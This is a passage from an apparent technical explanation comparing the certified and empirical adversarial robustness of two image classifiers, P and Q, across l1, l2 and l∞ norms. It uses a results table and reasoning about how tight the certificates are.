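| Clean accuracy | 62% | 65% |

The results then go in a second table, with every certificate marked as native or converted:

| Norm and radius | P, certified | P, under attack | Q, certified | Q, under attack |
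|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, 0.5 | 35%, native | 58% | 50%, converted from l2 | 63% |
| l2, 0.25 | 30%, native | 52% | 57%, native | 60% |
| l∞, 4/255 | 48%, native | 51% | 41%, converted from l2 | 50% |
| Union | 28% | 47% | 41% | 49% |

P leads by seven points of certified accuracy in l∞, and Q leads by 27 in l2. Q is more robust than P in l2, because Q's certified accuracy (57%) is higher than P's accuracy under attack (52%). The order in l∞ is less certain, because P's true robust accuracy lies between 48% and 51% and Q's between 41% and 50%. The two models could be equally robust in l∞, and Q's lower score may come from the conversion.

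Q is the better choice for a user who needs guarantees in all three norms, because its union certified accuracy is 41% against P's 28%. P may still be the more robust model, since it could be robust on up to 47% of images. Running a tighter l1 and l2 verifier on P would show whether its low union score comes from the model or from the proof.
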